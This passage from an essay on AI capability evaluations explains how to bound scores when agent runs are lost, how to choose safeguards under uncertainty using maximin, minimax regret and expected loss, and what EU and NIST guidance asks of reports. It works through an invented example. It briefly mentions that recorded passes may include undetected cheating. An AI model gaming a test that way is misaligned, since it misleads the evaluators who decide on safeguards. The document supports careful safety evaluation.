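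Whether a way of counting lost runs is cautious therefore depends on the claim being made. Scoring all 20 lost runs as failures gives 54%, which is cautious for a company thinking of buying the system but is the most favorable figure for a developer who wants to show that the system is below a danger threshold. Dropping the lost runs doesn't solve the problem. In the version with 10,000 tasks, the conventional interval around the complete-case score is 66.5–68.5%, which looks like strong evidence that the system is below 70%, although scores up to 74% fit the data.

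In the earlier example of a filter that blocked correct answers about weapons, the older and newer models both had a complete-case score of 33%. If the danger threshold were 50%, the older model could not have crossed it on those questions, because its upper bound was 40%, but the newer model could have, because its upper bound was 60%.

A low upper bound is necessary but not sufficient for a safety claim of this kind. It accounts only for what the lost runs could have added with the harness and limits used, and switching harnesses alone changed one model's Terminal-Bench score by about 20 points. A high lower bound can also be wrong, because some of the recorded passes may be undetected cheating.

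### Decision rules for an undecided case

Suppose the threshold on this schedule is 70% and the developer has to decide now whether to use safeguards. Using them means a loss of 1 unit whether or not they are needed. Going without them means no loss if the score is below 70% and a loss of 5 units if it is 70% or more.

| Action | Loss if the score is 70% or more | Loss if it is below 70% | Worst loss | Worst regret |
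|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add safeguards | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Go without | 5 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

Manski starts from the principle, which decision theorists agree on, that one should never choose an action if another is at least as good in every possible case and better in some. This principle settles the decision when the whole range is on one side of the threshold. When the range spans the threshold, several rules are reasonable. Below, ℓ(a, s) is the loss from action a if the true score is s.

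- Maximin chooses the action whose worst result is least bad. It minimizes the largest ℓ(a, s) over all scores in the range.
- Minimax regret compares each action with the best one for the same score. It minimizes the largest value of ℓ(a, s) − min_b ℓ(b, s), where b runs over all the available actions.
- Expected loss requires a prior, which is a probability π(s) for each score. It minimizes Σ_s π(s) ℓ(a, s).

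Safeguards are the better choice here under both maximin and minimax regret. The worst-case loss is 1 with safeguards and 5 without them, and the maximum regret is 1 with safeguards and 4 without them. The expected loss is 1 with safeguards and 5p without them, where p is the probability that the score is at least 70%, so safeguards reduce expected loss if p is above 20%.

The score reaches 70% only if at least 16 of the 20 lost runs would have passed, and the chance of that depends heavily on the prior:

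| Prior for the lost runs | Chance of at least 16 passes | Expected loss without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Every total from 0 to 20 is equally likely | 24% | 1.19 |
| Each run is a separate coin toss | 0.6% | 0.03 |
| Each run passes at the rate of scored runs of the same length | About 1 in 9,000 | 0.0006 |

The first two priors both seem to express ignorance, but they lead to opposite decisions. A developer who uses expected loss should therefore publish the prior and defend it like any other assumption. Maximin and minimax regret are for people who don't find any prior credible.

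### Where the rules part

Varying the cost of safeguards while keeping the cost of a missed crossing at 5 shows where the rules lead to different choices. The last column uses the first prior in the table above.

| Cost of safeguards | Maximin | Minimax regret | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add | Add | Add |
| 2 | Add | Add | Go without |
| 3 | Add | Go without | Go without |
| 6 | Go without | Go without | Go without |

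If safeguards cost 3 units, maximin still favors adding them because they limit the loss to 3 instead of 5. Minimax regret favors going without them, because adding them would waste 3 units if the score is below 70%, while wrongly going without them would lose only 2 units more than adding them.

For the most serious risks, the two losses could differ far more. If a missed crossing meant a loss of 1,000 and safeguards a loss of 1, safeguards would be the better choice even under the coin-toss prior, because the expected loss without them would be about 6. Under the third prior, the expected loss without safeguards would be 0.11, so going without them would still be better. However, a 1 in 1,000 chance that the assumption behind that prior is wrong, and that the score is really above 70%, would be enough to reverse the decision.

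Losses also matter when no outcomes are missing and the only uncertainty is sampling error. Manski criticizes fixing one error rate at 5% whatever the consequences, and measures regret as the probability of an error multiplied by the loss it causes. Suppose adding safeguards means a loss of 1, missing a crossing means a loss of 5, and the developer goes without safeguards if the estimated score is low enough. If the true score is right at the threshold, a chance α of missing the crossing gives a regret of (5 − 1)α, or 4α. If the true score is just below the threshold, the chance of adding needless safeguards is 1 − α, and so is the regret. The larger regret is smallest when the two are equal, at α = 20%. A 5% error rate would be right if the loss from a missed crossing were 20 times the loss from safeguards.

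### Choosing between two systems

A company choosing between two agents faces a similar problem without a threshold. Suppose agent A is the invented system, with a range of 54–74%, and agent B passed 57 tasks and lost four runs, for a range of 57–61%. Under maximin, the company picks B because its lower bound is higher. Under minimax regret, it picks A, because A can be at most 7 points worse than B (61 − 54), while B can be up to 17 points worse than A (74 − 57).

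Manski shows that someone who can divide the work should do so under minimax regret. The share that goes to B is

(U_B − L_A) / [(U_B − L_A) + (U_A − L_B)]

where L and U are the lower and upper bounds. Here it is 7/24, or 29%, and the worst regret falls from 7 points to about 5. Maximin would still give all the work to B.

Releasing a model to a limited group first is a similar compromise, but it protects less well against a dangerous skill. Giving a model only part of some ordinary work reduces the possible loss in proportion, but a single malicious user in the first group might be able to do most of the harm.

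### Does any gap justify restriction?

One objection to using the upper bound for safety decisions is that it makes restriction too easy to justify. If a system failed all 30 of its scored runs and the other 70 were lost, its upper bound would be 70%. Every large evaluation has some gaps, so anyone who wants to restrict a system could point to them. Needless restriction is also a mistake. Manski quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas on tests of whether dioxins are harmful, in which false positives lead to overregulation and false negatives to underregulation.

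But people can often narrow a gap. In the earlier example, the evaluator reran ten of the 20 lost runs, chosen at random, and got a range of about 57–68% after allowing for sampling error, which is below the 70% threshold. An evaluator who can't rerun anything can instead defend an assumption, for example that the lost runs' odds of success were within a factor of five of the scored runs' odds. The upper end of the range is then 68.4%, and anyone who still wants to restrict the system has to explain why the odds differed by more than that.

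Waiting for better data can also be worth a lot. Under the prior that makes every total equally likely, adding safeguards immediately gives an expected loss of 1, the lowest possible without more data. A developer who first learned all 20 results would add safeguards only when they were needed, which lowers the expected loss to 0.24. Recovering the missing results is worthwhile if it costs less than the difference, about three-quarters of the price of the safeguards.

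Using the upper bound also gives the developer a reason to help fill in the missing results. If lost runs on a test of a dangerous skill count as failures, the developer benefits when those results stay missing.

This reply is weaker when nobody can fill the gap. Kline and Tamer note that collecting new data can be expensive and that sometimes no plausible data would give a single answer. An outside evaluator whose access has ended can't rerun the tasks, and the logs may not support any useful assumption. The decision then depends on how much harm each of the two mistakes would do, and a restriction may be reasonable even though there is little evidence of a crossing.

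### What official guidance requires

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* comes closest to an official rule for undecided cases. It is part of a voluntary code of practice that developers can use to comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it define measurable tiers of capability for the main risks. They may proceed with a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable, after including a safety margin. Otherwise they have to hold back or restrict the model, add safeguards and assess it again. If an evaluation is the main evidence and its range crosses a tier, the developer would struggle to determine that the risks are acceptable.

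The margin has to reflect the limits of the assessment, including the past accuracy of similar assessments and the chance that testers failed to draw out the model's full abilities. The code doesn't set the size of the margin. One way to apply the margin to missing outcomes would be to require the upper end of the range to be below the tier, with some room for other errors.

The code also allows lighter treatment for a model that is about as safe as an accepted reference model. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. If the reference model scored 70% on the full schedule, the invented system's complete-case score of 67.5% would appear to meet this condition, but its 54–74% range includes scores above 70%, so it might not. The code calls for developers to allow a wide enough margin for measurement errors and missing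 information about the reference model.

Signatories must also send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the decision to proceed and describes the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. When outcomes are missing, a tipping point would describe such a condition.

The details of how a developer judges risks belong in its safety framework. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, compared the code with frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. In May 2025, Anthropic had not determined that Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold for stricter safeguards, but it applied them because it could not clearly rule that out. METR's judgment of GPT-5.6 Sol shows that other evidence can sometimes settle the question even when the main estimate is unusable.

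American and international guidance mainly covers how to run tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark*, the draft's recommendations include reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and avoiding overgeneralized claims. That is good advice, but an ordinary standard error doesn't include the uncertainty from missing outcomes.

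*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the NIST draft and represents nine countries and the EU. It advises evaluators to document any problem, consider rerunning the affected part and record their response. It also advises them to keep full logs, including those of any model that graded the answers. It has no rule for counting runs that remain lost, and it leaves the interpretation of results and the special problems of testing agents to other documents.

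The guidance also recommends preregistration, in which evaluators write and approve their experiments and a draft of the report before testing the model. A draft with empty columns for missing runs would force them to decide in advance how to count those runs.

### What a report should contain

The banking study by Khatchadourian is a good model for reporting missing outcomes. Its main results table counts the successes, known outcomes and unknown outcomes for every version of the agent, so readers can recalculate the bounds. Of the 1,080 scheduled runs, 47 have unknown outcomes. One figure shows the worst-case bounds alongside the bootstrap intervals, with separate labels.

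The study also shows why a report needs the number of scheduled items. In the main comparison, 98.2% of the answers judge B returned were valid verdicts (644 of 656). But 916 proposed actions needed a verdict, so the judge provided a valid one for only 70.3% of them. A report with only the first percentage would have hidden most of the missing verdicts. A report also needs a separate count of missing data for each measure, since 47 runs lacked outcomes but 33 lacked usable cost records.

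A report on the invented evaluation could begin with the rules that the evaluator fixed beforehand:

- The estimand is the share of these 100 tasks that the system passes, with one run per task and a stated harness and time limit.
- Timeouts count as failures. Runs lost to crashes or infrastructure faults count as missing, and the evaluator does not retry them.
- The threshold is 70%. Safeguards cost 1 and a missed crossing costs 5.
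- The evaluator will consider differences of up to a factor of two between the odds of success of lost and scored runs.

Next come the counts. The causes here are the ones from the earlier example in which 12 runs failed before the agent's first action.

| Task length | Scheduled | Scored | Passed | Lost before the first action | Crashed partway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 40 | 38 | 34 | 2 | 0 |
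| Medium | 40 | 32 | 18 | 5 | 3 |
| Long | 20 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| All | 100 | 80 | 54 | 12 | 8 |

The results follow, with each range beside the assumption it needs and the evidence that would support it:

| Assumption about the lost runs | Score on the schedule | Evidence to provide |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54–74% | The counts above |
| The 12 early losses resemble scored runs of the same length | 59.6–67.6% | Logs showing when each run stopped; a check that the affected tasks were not unusually hard or easy |
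| None was likelier to pass than scored runs of the same length | 54–62.3% | Transcripts showing that agents were stuck before the crashes |
| Odds of success within a factor of two | 59.9–65.0% | Results of similar runs recovered after earlier faults |
| Missing at random given length | 62.3% | Evidence that neither the early faults nor the crashes depended on how the run was going |

The report should add the 45.8–81.2% interval for tasks in general and warn that this interval treats the tested tasks as a random sample. It should also give the tipping point: the score reaches 70% only if at least 16 of the 20 lost runs would have passed, while the expected number is 8.3 if outcomes are missing at random.

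Finally, the report should explain the decision. The second row of the table doesn't rule out a score of 70%, because it uses the average number of passes expected from the 12 early losses. Assuming all eight crashed runs would have passed, the score reaches 70% if at least eight of those 12 would have passed too. The chance of that is about 15%, allowing for uncertainty in the pass rates of the scored runs. Safeguards become worthwhile at 20% with these costs, so the developer can go without them. If a missed crossing cost 10 instead of 5, the cutoff would be 10% and the same evidence would justify safeguards.

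The report can also identify the most useful next step, which here is to rerun the 12 tasks whose runs were lost before the agent did anything. Because the agent hadn't started, new attempts are fair replacements. If seven or fewer of them pass, the score is below 70% however the eight crashed runs would have turned out.
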